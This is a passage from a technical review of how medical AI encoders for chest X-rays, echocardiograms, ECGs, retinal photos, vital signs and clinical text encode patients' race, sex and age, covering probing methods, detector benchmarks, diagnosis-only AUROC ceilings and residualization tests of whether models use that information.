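Race could be predicted about as well from an encoder trained without X-rays as from one trained on X-rays to detect disease. The score of 0.78 is therefore not evidence that training to detect disease caused the encoder to encode race. A head can still use the information, whatever its origin.

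**Matched cohorts.** Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than Asian and White patients, and 49% of them are women, compared with 40% of White patients. A probe can use both differences to predict race. To reduce these differences, researchers can resample the test patients so that the groups have similar ages and rates of disease, or select a balanced sample from the start. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* used a balanced sample of 480 X-rays, spread equally over groups defined by sex, age and race. Researchers can match patients only on characteristics that the hospital recorded.

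Kim and colleagues had 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients, nearly four each on average, and sicker patients usually have more. Treating each image as a separate person gives the sickest patients extra weight and makes the result look more precise than it is. Averaging each patient's vectors or keeping one image per patient avoids this. Liu and colleagues kept all of each patient's notes but resampled whole patients to calculate their margins of error.

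### Comparing groups without a probe

Researchers can also compare where patient groups lie in the representation. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each patient has a position along each direction, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the positions of two groups through

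D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each group at or below position x. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* applied this test to 3,000 CheXpert patients, 1,000 from each of three racial groups, after resampling for age and disease. It compared women with men and each pair of racial groups on the three components that mainly captured disease. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed significant differences for the commercial-style encoder, which is available to developers only through a programming interface, compared with four for an ordinary model trained on CheXpert. Repeating the analysis with one scan per patient didn't change the conclusions.

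Comparing components can miss demographic information that probing detects. In the ordinary model, the test found no significant difference between women and men along any of the first four components. But Glocker and colleagues had probed the same model and predicted sex with an AUROC above 0.90. The information about sex was present, but not along the directions in which patients varied most. Comparing components can show whether demographic differences line up with disease, but it can't rule out demographic information in a representation.

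Clustering methods group patients with similar vectors and check whether the groups differ in their demographic makeup. Geometric methods compare the average vectors of two demographic groups, for example by measuring the distance between them. This distance needs a baseline because the averages of two random samples differ even when both samples come from the same population. If each vector has d independent numbers with a variance of 1, and two such samples have n patients each, the expected squared distance between their averages is 2d/n. For 768 numbers and 500 patients per sample, that is about 3.1, or a distance of roughly 1.75. A fixed threshold that works for short vectors can therefore produce false positives for long ones.

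### ShortKit-ML

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods in one software package, because each method misses some information. The package tests for information about a sensitive attribute that remains in the embedding once the diagnosis is known. The paper benchmarks the 13 detectors that need only embeddings and labels, and counts how many raise a flag.

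Their CheXpert test used 2,000 samples and seven encoders: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, DINOv2, RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP. Their MIMIC-CXR test used about 1,500 samples and four of these encoders: RAD-DINO, MedSigLIP and the two ViT models. They split age into two groups at 60 and, in MIMIC-CXR, grouped race as White or non-White. The table shows how many of the seven encoders each detector flagged on CheXpert.

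| Detector | What it examines | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether a classifier can predict the attribute | 6 | 0 |
| Bias-aware clustering | Whether clusters of patients reveal group differences | 7 | 7 |
| Statistical tests | Each number in the vector separately | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric analysis | Distances between groups | 0 | 0 |
| Bias direction | A direction that separates the groups | 7 | 7 |
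| Sufficient input subsets | Whether a small part of the vector is enough | 7 | 7 |
| Frequency | Frequency patterns in the vector | 7 | 7 |
| Demographic parity | How often a model flags each group | 7 | 7 |
| Equalized odds | Error rates in each group | 5 | 5 |
| Intersectional analysis | Gaps between combinations of groups | 7 | 7 |
| GroupDRO, GCE and SSA (three detectors) | Behaviour of a model during training | 0 | 0 |

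Between 6 and 8 of the 13 detectors agreed on each encoder for sex, and 6 or 7 agreed for age and race. On MIMIC-CXR, 5 or 6 agreed for sex and 5 agreed for age and race.

These counts overstate the evidence. Cajas and colleagues also tested 12 of the detectors on artificial vectors with no difference between groups, and three of them (bias direction, sufficient input subsets and demographic parity) flagged a difference every time. Without those three, the CheXpert counts for sex fall to between 3 and 5 of 10. The frequency detector also did so every time when the artificial vectors had 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's vectors have 768. Excluding it too would leave 2 to 4 of 9.

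Requiring at least 7 of the 12 detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms on artificial data. With this threshold, however, none of the four MIMIC-CXR encoders would test positive for sex, even though a probe on RAD-DINO's MIMIC-CXR embeddings predicted sex almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.990. The number of detectors that flag an attribute is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a representation encodes it. The count also combines different kinds of measurement, since a probe measures encoding, whereas demographic parity and equalized odds compare a model's outputs across groups.

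The probes missed race on every encoder, which Cajas and colleagues suggest is because race is encoded in a weak, scattered or nonlinear form. Nonlinearity is an unlikely explanation for RAD-DINO, because Askari and Golnari's linear probe predicted race on CheXpert as well as their MLP did. Askari and Golnari used 15,000 patients and reported AUROC, while Cajas and colleagues used 2,000 samples and reported a yes-or-no flag. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Yes-or-no flags also hide how much easier one attribute is to predict than another. On each encoder, exactly the same detectors flagged age and race, although Askari and Golnari's probes predicted age much better than race.

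To test the package outside medicine, Cajas and colleagues ran it on 10,000 celebrity photographs, in which gender has known links to blond hair, heavy makeup and being labelled attractive. Ten of the 13 detectors flagged each link. Three of those ten always raise a flag, and excluding them leaves 7 of 10.

To test whether disease could explain the medical results, they also repeated the analysis among patients with the same finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Averaged over three encoders, 6.6 of 13 detectors flagged sex on CheXpert (five findings) and 6.3 flagged race (four findings, because the fifth had too few patients in the smaller group). Without the three detectors that always raise a flag, the averages were 3.6 of 10 for sex and 3.3 of 10 for race. On MIMIC-CXR, the average for sex was 7.0 of 13, or 4.0 of 10 without those three, but there were too few non-White patients for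 a reliable result on race.

A separate breakdown gives lower counts for CheXpert. Only one detector flagged sex among its 259 X-rays labelled "No Finding", and it was one of the three that always flag sex. In MIMIC-CXR, five detectors, including the probe, flagged sex among such X-rays. The matched analysis therefore suggests that something other than the diagnosis reveals sex, but the evidence is moderate and varies between hospitals.

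### How disease alone can reveal a group

Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B have a disease, and that a representation contains only the diagnosis. The best a probe can do is give patients with the disease a higher score for belonging to group A.

If one patient is drawn at random from each group, the chance that the patient from A is ill and the patient from B is healthy is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the probe ranks those pairs correctly. The chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In the remaining 46% of pairs, both patients have the same diagnosis, so their scores tie and each pair counts as one half. The AUROC is therefore 0.42 + 0.46/2 = 0.65.

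He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the general formula for the best AUROC that a yes-or-no diagnosis can achieve by itself:

diagnosis-only ceiling = 1/2 + |β|/2,

where β is the difference between the two groups' rates of disease. Here β is 0.3, which again gives 0.65.

A single diagnosis rarely separates demographic groups well. In the MIMIC-CXR sample that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of X-rays from White patients and 16% of those from Black patients showed fluid around the lungs. A probe that detected only this fluid could separate the two groups with an AUC of at most 0.555, far below the average of 0.83 that Kim and colleagues' probes achieved in the same collection. Several diagnoses together, or differences in severity, could raise this limit.

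### Leakage conditional on diagnosis

A representation has conditional leakage if it reveals a patient's group beyond what the diagnosis already reveals. In other words, among patients with the same diagnosis, the vector still carries information about the group. To measure it, He and colleagues compute the AUROC separately for patients with and without the disease, then average the two:

conditional AUROC = Σ n_d1 n_d0 AUROC_d / Σ n_d1 n_d0,

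where d is the diagnosis and n_d1 and n_d0 are the numbers of patients from each group with that diagnosis. A result of 0.5 means that the probe found nothing beyond the diagnosis.

An audit of the whole population can miss conditional leakage because its AUROC also counts pairs of patients with different diagnoses. In the example above, such pairs make up 54% of the total. Suppose a probe ranks 80% of the same-diagnosis pairs correctly, for a conditional AUROC of 0.80, but only half of the others. Its overall AUROC is 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.638. That is below the ceiling of 0.65, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the vectors reveal only the diagnosis.

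He and colleagues found a real case in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The diagnosis was a pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which is a treatment and not a demographic characteristic. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others, so the ceiling was 0.886. After they removed the overall linear signal for the tube from RAD-DINO's vectors, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.804, which passes the comparison with the ceiling. But a probe that also received the diagnosis had a conditional AUROC of 0.771. (Their proof that this conflict is unavoidable, and the removal method they built on it, belong with the other methods of concept erasure.)

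A score above the ceiling proves that the vectors reveal more than the diagnosis, but a score below it does not show whether they do. Even the conditional AUROC can be unreliable when one combination of labels is rare. In the New Zealand data, for example, each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

Diagnosis accounted for little of the demographic signal in the largest test of whether it explains that signal. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, studied 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients in New York. They trained classifiers on frozen vectors from small patches of each slide and grouped cases by the wording of the diagnosis in the pathology report. The table averages results over organs.

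| Attribute | AUROC, all cases | Drop when comparing cases with similar diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | 0.010 |
| Age group | 0.733 | 0.022 |
| Race | 0.662 | 0.012 |

A control with random labels changed by less than 0.001 on average, so splitting the cases into smaller sets doesn't explain the drops. Patients get older between visits, so Chen and colleagues split the age data by case. This makes the age figures less reliable than the others, because slides from one patient could appear in both training and test data.

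Reports with similar wording can also describe different illnesses. For example, two reports may both describe an invasive breast cancer when one tumour is far more advanced. If severity differs between groups, the classifier can still use it to predict the group. Biopsy practices may differ too. Conditional leakage therefore means information beyond the recorded diagnosis, but that information may still be related to disease.

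### What follows from a positive probe result

A positive result on new patients, with proper controls, shows that someone who has the embeddings and knows the demographic group of some patients could infer the group of similar patients. That alone is a privacy risk for anyone who shares embeddings in place of records.

A probe that predicts a demographic attribute from a disease model's representation doesn't show that the model uses the attribute, because the probe learns its own weights instead of using those of the disease head. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with objects that vary in colour and shape. A new classifier may identify shape perfectly from a representation learned for colour, even if the colour classifier doesn't use shape.

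A positive probe result has been described as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses the attribute. With a linear probe, a positive result is not always necessary, because a nonlinear head could use information that the probe misses. Showing that a head uses the attribute requires a test of dependence.

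## Which medical data reveal race, sex and age, and why?

Researchers can predict sex and age from X-rays, heart scans, retinal photographs and electrocardiograms. Results for race range from near chance to an AUROC of 0.99, partly because methods differ. A network trained to recognise race can use anything in the raw image, while a probe can use only what an encoder trained for another purpose has kept. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a network trained to predict race from mammograms, but only 0.79 to 0.83 for race models built on networks trained to measure breast density.

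### Chest X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from chest X-rays, although radiologists widely believed that nobody could tell race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University in Atlanta. The AUROC for Asian, Black and White patients was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from a different collection. Similar networks reached an AUROC of 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

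The networks could also predict race from badly degraded images. One filter removed so much structure that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were looking at an X-ray, but the networks still predicted race accurately. In most cases, predictions from one ninth of an image were almost as accurate as those from the whole image. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) kept only the number of pixels at each shade of grey, which discards all shapes, and still obtained an AUROC of 0.77.

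Encoders trained to detect disease keep less of this signal. Glocker and colleagues' probes reached about 0.78 on CheXpert. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a disease encoder on MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and obtained 0.64 for race on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. They used only frontal views, with one image per patient. They also randomly rotated and flipped the training images, and earlier research had found that such changes weaken demographic signals.

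### A frozen model against three radiologists

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three radiologists and a model on the same balanced sample of 480 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The model was a linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder of CheXzero, which had learned by matching X-rays to their reports. The radiologists each had more than ten years of experience in chest imaging and saw no other information about the patients.

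The classifier's AUROC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. The radiologists identified sex fairly well, age much less accurately, and race only slightly better than by guessing. The comparison favours the model, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples while the radiologists had no training in the task. CheXzero had also been trained on MIMIC-CXR images.

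Among MIMIC-CXR patients with disease, the same model was more likely to classify women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy. The underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. On 666 CheXpert images, the model detected three conditions at least as well as the radiologists, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than theirs did.

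Yang and colleagues also tested 48 findings on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 findings, and the gap between the youngest adults and the over-80s exceeded 20 points for 45. The age gap was 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, meaning the model found every tube in one age group and none in the other. Some of these estimates probably rest on very few patients.

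They suggest that the encoded demographic information could explain the gaps, but they did not test this. The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. A shift in those groups' scores, whatever its cause, would produce both results when every group has the same threshold.

### Heart ultrasound and electrocardiograms

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) from 99,909 patients at Stanford and tested them there and at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. They also trained networks on videos from Cedars-Sinai. The table gives the AUROC for sex and race and the average error for age, all for the same view of the heart.

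| Attribute | Trained and tested at Stanford | Trained at Stanford, tested at Cedars-Sinai | Trained and tested at Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Age | 7.4 years | 9.3 years | 9.7 years |
| White | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Black | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Asian | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Duffy and colleagues concluded that age and sex prediction carried over between hospitals, but race prediction did not carry over well. But the AUROC for sex fell by as much, in absolute terms, as any of the AUROCs for race. The clearer difference is that sex prediction remained accurate at both hospitals, while race prediction was modest at Stanford and close to chance for the networks trained at Cedars-Sinai. Combining four views of the heart raised the Cedars-Sinai AUROCs for race to between 0.60 and 0.72.

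Electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, also reveal sex and, less precisely, age. Chen and Seita (2026), in *TIBECG*, trained classifiers on 6,386 hospital recordings, using one of the 12 leads at a time. The typical lead gave an AUROC of 0.79 for sex and an average age error of 11 years. One lead on the front of the chest reached 0.85 for sex. The nine scores that a diagnostic model produced from a recording alone predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.67.

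These figures may be slightly high because Chen and Seita chose the classifier with the best test score out of three and could not confirm that the training and test recordings came from different people. They did not test race. *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (2026) predicted age and gender from the embeddings of a model trained on electrocardiograms and pulse waves. Its predictions explained 61% of the variation in age.

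### Retinal photographs

Photographs of the back of the eye reveal race, sex and age. The review *Deep Learning Algorithms for Screening and Diagnosis of Systemic Diseases* reports AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.97 for sex and above 0.90 for ethnicity, with average age errors of about 2 to 6 years. Performance can drop on photographs from outside the training dataset. In *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a model trained on 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, predicted sex with 86.5% accuracy on UK Biobank photographs but 78.6% on outside data.

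### Vital signs

Four routine vital signs contain some information about race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from the first 24 hours of intensive care, recorded in eICU, a database covering 208 American hospitals. They matched patients from different racial groups on age, gender, admission diagnosis and severity of illness, then trained standard classifiers to tell the groups apart.

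The best classifier distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.74 (844 in each group). Its AUROC was also 0.74 for Hispanic against Black patients (222 in each group), and 0.67 for Hispanic against White patients (392 in each group). Logistic regression reached only 0.61 for Black against White patients, which means that much of the signal lies in combinations of measurements that a linear model can't use. The AUROC did not fall when Black and White patients were matched on exact age; it was 0.78 in that smaller sample.

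### Clinical text

Models can infer race from nursing notes even after researchers redact explicit mentions, and in the STEER study, models predicted demographic attributes from time-series hospital records with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.87. Cancer pathology reports may be an exception. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on 3.5 million reports from six American cancer registries to turn each report into 400 numbers. They then trained one model to predict where in the body the cancer started and another to predict race.

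Shivanna and colleagues ranked the 400 numbers by their importance to each model. Only 12 were in the top 50 for both. These 12 made up 40% of the total importance in the cancer-site model but 6.5% in the race model. When the researchers removed them and retrained the cancer-site model, its accuracy fell by 0.07%. Its F1 score changed by at most 1.1 points for White, Black and Asian patients, but fell by about 6.5 points for the small group recorded as "other".

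The overlap of 12 numbers is about twice what chance would produce, since two unrelated lists of 50 drawn from 400 would share about six (50 × 50 / 400). Retraining also allows the cancer-site model to use the same information from elsewhere in the vector, so stable accuracy doesn't rule out that the model uses race.

It is unclear how much these embeddings reveal about race. The model that predicted race was 84% accurate, but 84.2% of the reports came from White patients, so guessing "White" every time would be about as accurate. Shivanna and colleagues think information about race is spread thinly across the embedding. The reports might also contain little information about race.

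### Anatomy and ageing

Sex and age affect the body in ways that scans show directly. Men's and women's hearts differ in structure, and the heart changes shape with age. Standard ultrasound measurements of the heart vary little by race, which is consistent with models predicting race less accurately from echocardiograms.

Pigment is a likely source of the ethnicity signal in retinal photographs. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios et al., 2025) scored the background colour of the retina in 44,320 UK Biobank participants. Scores were higher in people with darker skin and hair, and 17 of the 20 genetic regions associated with the score had known links to hair, skin or eye colour. Average scores differed strongly between ethnic groups, but the groups overlapped widely. A classifier that appears to recognise ethnicity may therefore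 be detecting pigment, which matches recorded ethnicity only loosely. The study did not test how well the score alone predicts ethnicity.

In heart MRI, most of the signal for race comes from outside the heart. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, studied 218 Black and 218 White people matched on age and sex, all scanned at one British site. A network distinguished the two groups with 95.9% accuracy (chance is 50%). Cropping the images to the heart cut accuracy to 55.4%, while blurring the heart left it at 91.3%. Outlines of the heart's chambers alone gave 74.2%, so the heart also contains some signal.

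In heat maps, the regions that most influenced the network were mainly tissue outside the heart, such as fat under the skin, and image artefacts. The Black participants had a higher average body mass index (28.6 versus 26.9), so differences in fat are plausible. But some of the artefacts arise when the scanner's magnetic field interacts with body tissue, which makes it hard to separate the effects of anatomy from those of the equipment.

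Gichoya and colleagues looked for a similar source in chest X-rays and didn't find one. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55. When they removed the brightest parts of the image to exclude bone, the AUROC for Black patients was still about 0.95. Networks predicted race better from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs, and best from the whole image.

### Disease and the mix of patients

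Recorded diagnoses explain little of the race signal in chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.61 from disease labels alone, and 0.65 from age, sex, disease and body size together. Networks given the images still reached 0.91 to 0.95 on X-rays labelled "No Finding". However, a network trained on data with equal rates of disease in each group reached only 0.75, which suggests a larger role for disease. Balancing usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for part of that drop.

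Disease could explain more of the racial signal in echocardiograms. At Cedars-Sinai, 41% of the records for Black patients listed chronic kidney disease, compared with 25% of those for White patients. A simple model given only each patient's other illnesses separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the network did from echocardiogram videos. Duffy and colleagues did not repeat the video test on patients matched for these illnesses, so they could not show that the network relied on disease.

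One study tested the effects of age and sex by changing the mix of patients. With equal shares of men among White and non-White patients, the AUROC for race was 0.57. The researchers then built training sets with increasing shares of men among White patients and women among non-White patients. As the imbalance approached 100%, the AUROC for race rose to about 0.84, close to the network's AUROC for sex. Doing the same with age raised the AUROC for race to about 0.85. Unbalancing race in the same way barely affected the prediction of sex or age.

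This experiment shows that a network can appear to detect race when it is detecting sex or age, but not that this happens much in ordinary hospital data, where the imbalance is far smaller. In the original Cedars-Sinai data, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, and matching the groups by sex lowered the AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.57.

### Equipment, measurement and care

The way staff take an X-ray can also reveal race. Sutariya and Petersen cite research by Lotter that identified technical settings, such as the patient's position, as major contributors to race prediction. Sicker patients often have their X-rays taken in bed, so position may partly reflect how ill a patient is. But race prediction remained accurate when Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on images from a single type of machine or hospital site, so differences between machines are not the main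 source of the racial information.

The measurement method matters more for vital signs. Velichkovska and colleagues compared readings from bedside devices with those from an arterial line, a tube in an artery that gives more direct readings. The table shows how well different inputs separated Black from White patients. The rows for oxygen and blood pressure also include heart rate and breathing rate.

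| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter | 0.72 |
| Oxygen saturation from an arterial line | 0.60 |
| Blood pressure from an arm cuff | 0.64 |
| Blood pressure from an arterial line | 0.63 |
| Invasive measurements only | 0.64 |
| How often staff took measurements | 0.57 |

Skin colour affects pulse oximeter readings because the device shines light through the skin. The typical oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, while the arterial readings were almost the same (97.6% and 97.4%). A more accurate device could therefore remove part of the race signal and give doctors better information, whereas deleting oxygen saturation from the data would remove a measurement they need.

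The oximeter doesn't explain everything, since invasive measurements alone still gave 0.64. Doctors choose which patients get an arterial line, and the severity score used for matching may miss differences in how ill patients are. The frequency of measurement revealed little, but staff check vital signs so routinely that differences in care would barely show in the timing. Among patients with heart failure, the best classifier did no better than chance. That group was smaller, so this result may not hold in other data.

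### Differences between hospitals

A model can predict race by recognising the hospital if hospitals differ both in their mix of patients and in their devices or procedures. This is a concern for the vital signs result because the records came from many hospitals and the listed matching criteria did not include the hospital.

A purely local explanation is weaker for chest X-rays, since networks trained in one city predicted race accurately in others. It is also weaker for echocardiograms, since the Stanford network predicted race at Cedars-Sinai better than the network trained there did, so at least some of what it learned was not specific to Stanford. But both hospitals mainly used the same model of ultrasound machine, which may have helped the predictions carry over.

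## Does a model use the demographic information it encodes?

People who argue for removing demographic information from medical AI often assume that a model uses the information it encodes, and that this use causes unequal results. A probe tests only whether the model encodes the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers remove or change the demographic signal and see whether the predictions change. To test whether that use causes unequal results, they check whether the gap in results between groups changes too.

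The results so far are mixed. Models often encode sex and race even though their accuracy doesn't depend on either, but in some models the error rates of different groups correlate with how strongly the model encodes an attribute.

### Residualization

Kim and colleagues used residualization, which subtracts the part of an embedding that an attribute can predict. They applied it to 230,697 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with 24 patient attributes: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses such as heart failure. Their prediction heads detected ten findings recorded in the radiology reports, such as fluid around the lungs. Four of their six main encoders were trained on everyday images, one on scientific images and one on X-rays from the NIH collection.

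For each of the 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and encoder, they took four steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the embedding X from the attribute a.
2. Subtract the predicted part, X̃ = X − X̂(a).
3. Train a new linear head on X̃ to detect the finding.
4. Compute dependence = AUROC(X) − AUROC(X̃).

For an attribute with two values, the predicted part is essentially the group's average. Suppose one number in the embedding averages 2 in women and 1 in men. After the subtraction, a woman who had 2.5 and a man who had 1.5 both have 0.5, and both groups average 0.

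The table lists the five attributes with the largest dependence, followed by race and sex. The association column is the average of |log(odds ratio)| over the ten findings. An odds ratio compares the odds of a finding in patients with and without the attribute. A value of 0 in this column means no association, and 0.383 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5.

| Attribute | Encoding (AUROC of a probe) | Association with findings | Dependence |
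|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
| Age | explains 55.5% of variance | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.354 | 0.011 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.282 | 0.009 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.091 | below 0.001 |

Race ranked 14th of 24 for dependence and sex 21st. The order of the attributes was nearly the same for all six encoders.

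### Why heart failure matters more than sex

The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding explained 50.6% of the variance in dependence. For odds ratios above 1, each doubling was associated with a further drop of about 0.02 in AUROC. How strongly the embedding encoded the attribute added only 0.6 percentage points to the explained variance, although encoding and dependence had a rank correlation of about 0.5 among the 22 binary attributes.

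Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up in and around the lungs. Some of the X-ray features that reveal heart failure are therefore the same ones a head needs to detect these findings, so subtracting the information about heart failure also removes some of the information about the findings. A large dependence doesn't mean that the head detects the findings by predicting heart failure as an intermediate step.

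Race doesn't fit this pattern well. Its average association with the findings was slightly stronger than age's, but dependence on race was only an eighth as large as dependence on age. Kim and colleagues note that the association for race was concentrated in a few findings and came largely from other illnesses. They recommend that hospitals calculate odds ratios on their own patients to decide which attributes to check first, but odds ratios alone would have made race and age look about equally important here.

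The relationship also varied by finding. The researchers predicted dependence for each of the ten findings by fitting the relationship on the other nine. These predictions were more accurate than a simple average for six findings and less accurate for four.

### Dependence and the gaps between groups

Kim and colleagues next removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together. Overall AUROC fell by 0.026, less than the sum of the three separate drops, because the signals overlap. The gaps between women and men and between age groups didn't narrow on average. They grew by a mean of 0.0003 over 120 comparisons, and the test could have detected an average change of about 0.002. The gap shrank for some findings, such as fluid around the lungs (from 0.018 to 0.006), and grew for others, such as collapsed lung tissue (from 0.031 to 0.038).

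Removing race changed the average AUROC gap between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, and removing race as well made no further difference. There was also no sign that encoders more dependent on race had larger gaps. DINOv2 tied for the highest dependence (0.0018) but had the smallest gap (0.056), while the encoder with the lowest dependence (0.0011) had one of the largest (0.083).

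AUROC is largely insensitive to this way of removing race, which makes the result less surprising. Subtracting a racial group's average vector shifts a linear head's score by the same amount for everyone in that group, so the group's AUROC stays the same. The AUROC gap can change only because the new head learns different weights.

Error rates at a threshold can differ between groups much more than AUROC does. In the same data, the gaps in false positive rate for age and race were 0.14 to 0.17, compared with AUROC gaps of 0.05 to 0.07. The removal tests measured AUROC gaps. This difference in metrics may partly explain why Askari and Golnari, who measured underdiagnosis at a threshold, did see age gaps shrink after erasure.

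Predictions can also change when overall AUROC drops only slightly, as they did between the hospital-admission models that Licoppe and colleagues trained with and without race.

### Limits of residualization

Residualization tests whether a new head can perform as well without the attribute, not whether the original head used it. If the original head relied on sex but other features would have worked equally well, the new head can use those features instead, and the drop in performance will be close to zero. The measure is also associational, so it can't distinguish use of an attribute from use of image features that vary with it.

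The subtraction also removes only linear signal. An MLP could still predict sex and race accurately afterwards, so a nonlinear head might use them.

Kim and colleagues checked whether this affected their ranking. For age and body mass index, they replaced the linear regression in the first step with a neural network, and the order of the 24 attributes didn't change. (For an attribute with two values, a neural network can also predict only the two group averages, so the replacement would make no difference.)

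They then tested five attributes with a stronger method, which transforms each embedding into a large set of nonlinear features and repeatedly removes the directions in that space that predict the attribute. Removing random directions served as a control. As in the linear test, heart failure and age had the largest effects, and sex and race the smallest. But sex and race each had about one fifth the effect of heart failure, whereas race had only one twelfth in the linear test. The linear test may therefore understate how much demographic information a more flexible head could use. An MLP head trained on the residualized embeddings would test this more directly.

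All the main results come from one Boston hospital, where 60.5% of the X-rays were taken with portable machines, which staff typically use for patients too ill to move. The odds ratios and the dependence values come from the same patients, so both may reflect quirks of that hospital. Some diagnosis codes were recorded after the X-ray, and the X-ray itself can lead to the diagnosis, for example when it suggests heart failure. This doesn't seem to explain the result, because leaving out the five conditions that doctors can diagnose from images barely changed the slope (from 0.029 to 0.027).

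A smaller check on CheXpert Plus again found almost no dependence on race and a persistent racial gap. That dataset has no linked diagnosis codes, so the check couldn't test the odds-ratio result. The study also kept every encoder frozen, while hospitals often use models whose encoders are fine-tuned for the task.

### Looking for a shared direction

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) is the published version of a 2021 probing study by Glocker, Jones and colleagues. They left the information about race in place and examined whether the model used it. They argue that this depends on how the features for disease and race relate to each other.

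Suppose a representation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the model's disease score depends on x₁ + x₂. If sex is encoded as x₁ − x₂, changing that difference alone raises one number and lowers the other by the same amount, which leaves the disease score unchanged. If sex is instead encoded as x₁ + x₂, changing it also changes the disease score. A probe can predict sex perfectly in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show which one holds.

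To find out which case applies, Glocker and colleagues trained a second model to predict disease, sex and race together. If race helped to detect disease, training on race labels might improve detection, but the joint model's AUROC for "No Finding" on CheXpert was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary model. A probe predicted race from the ordinary model's representations much less accurately than the joint model did, with an average AUROC about 0.17 lower. This makes it less likely that detection failed to improve because the ordinary model already had all the racial information it could use.

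In the joint model, the first principal component, the direction along which patients varied most, mainly separated women from men. The second separated patients by disease, and race appeared mostly in the third and fourth. This suggests that the strongest signals for disease, sex and race are largely separate, but principal components are always at right angles to each other, so a weaker overlap could still exist.

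The ordinary model's scores for fluid around the lungs differed between Black patients and both White and Asian patients, even after the researchers resampled the CheXpert test patients to balance race, age and disease. The model detected 72% of cases in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. It could be using race, or the condition could look different or have less reliable labels in Black patients.

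Another comparison tested whether a model had learned a racial pattern specific to its training hospital. Among Black patients in MIMIC-CXR who had a finding, 25% received a false "No Finding" result, whether the model had trained on MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. After resampling, the MIMIC-CXR model's rate fell to 21%. The mix of test patients therefore explains most of that difference, though the two American hospitals could share the same bias. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak relationships.

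### Shortcut testing

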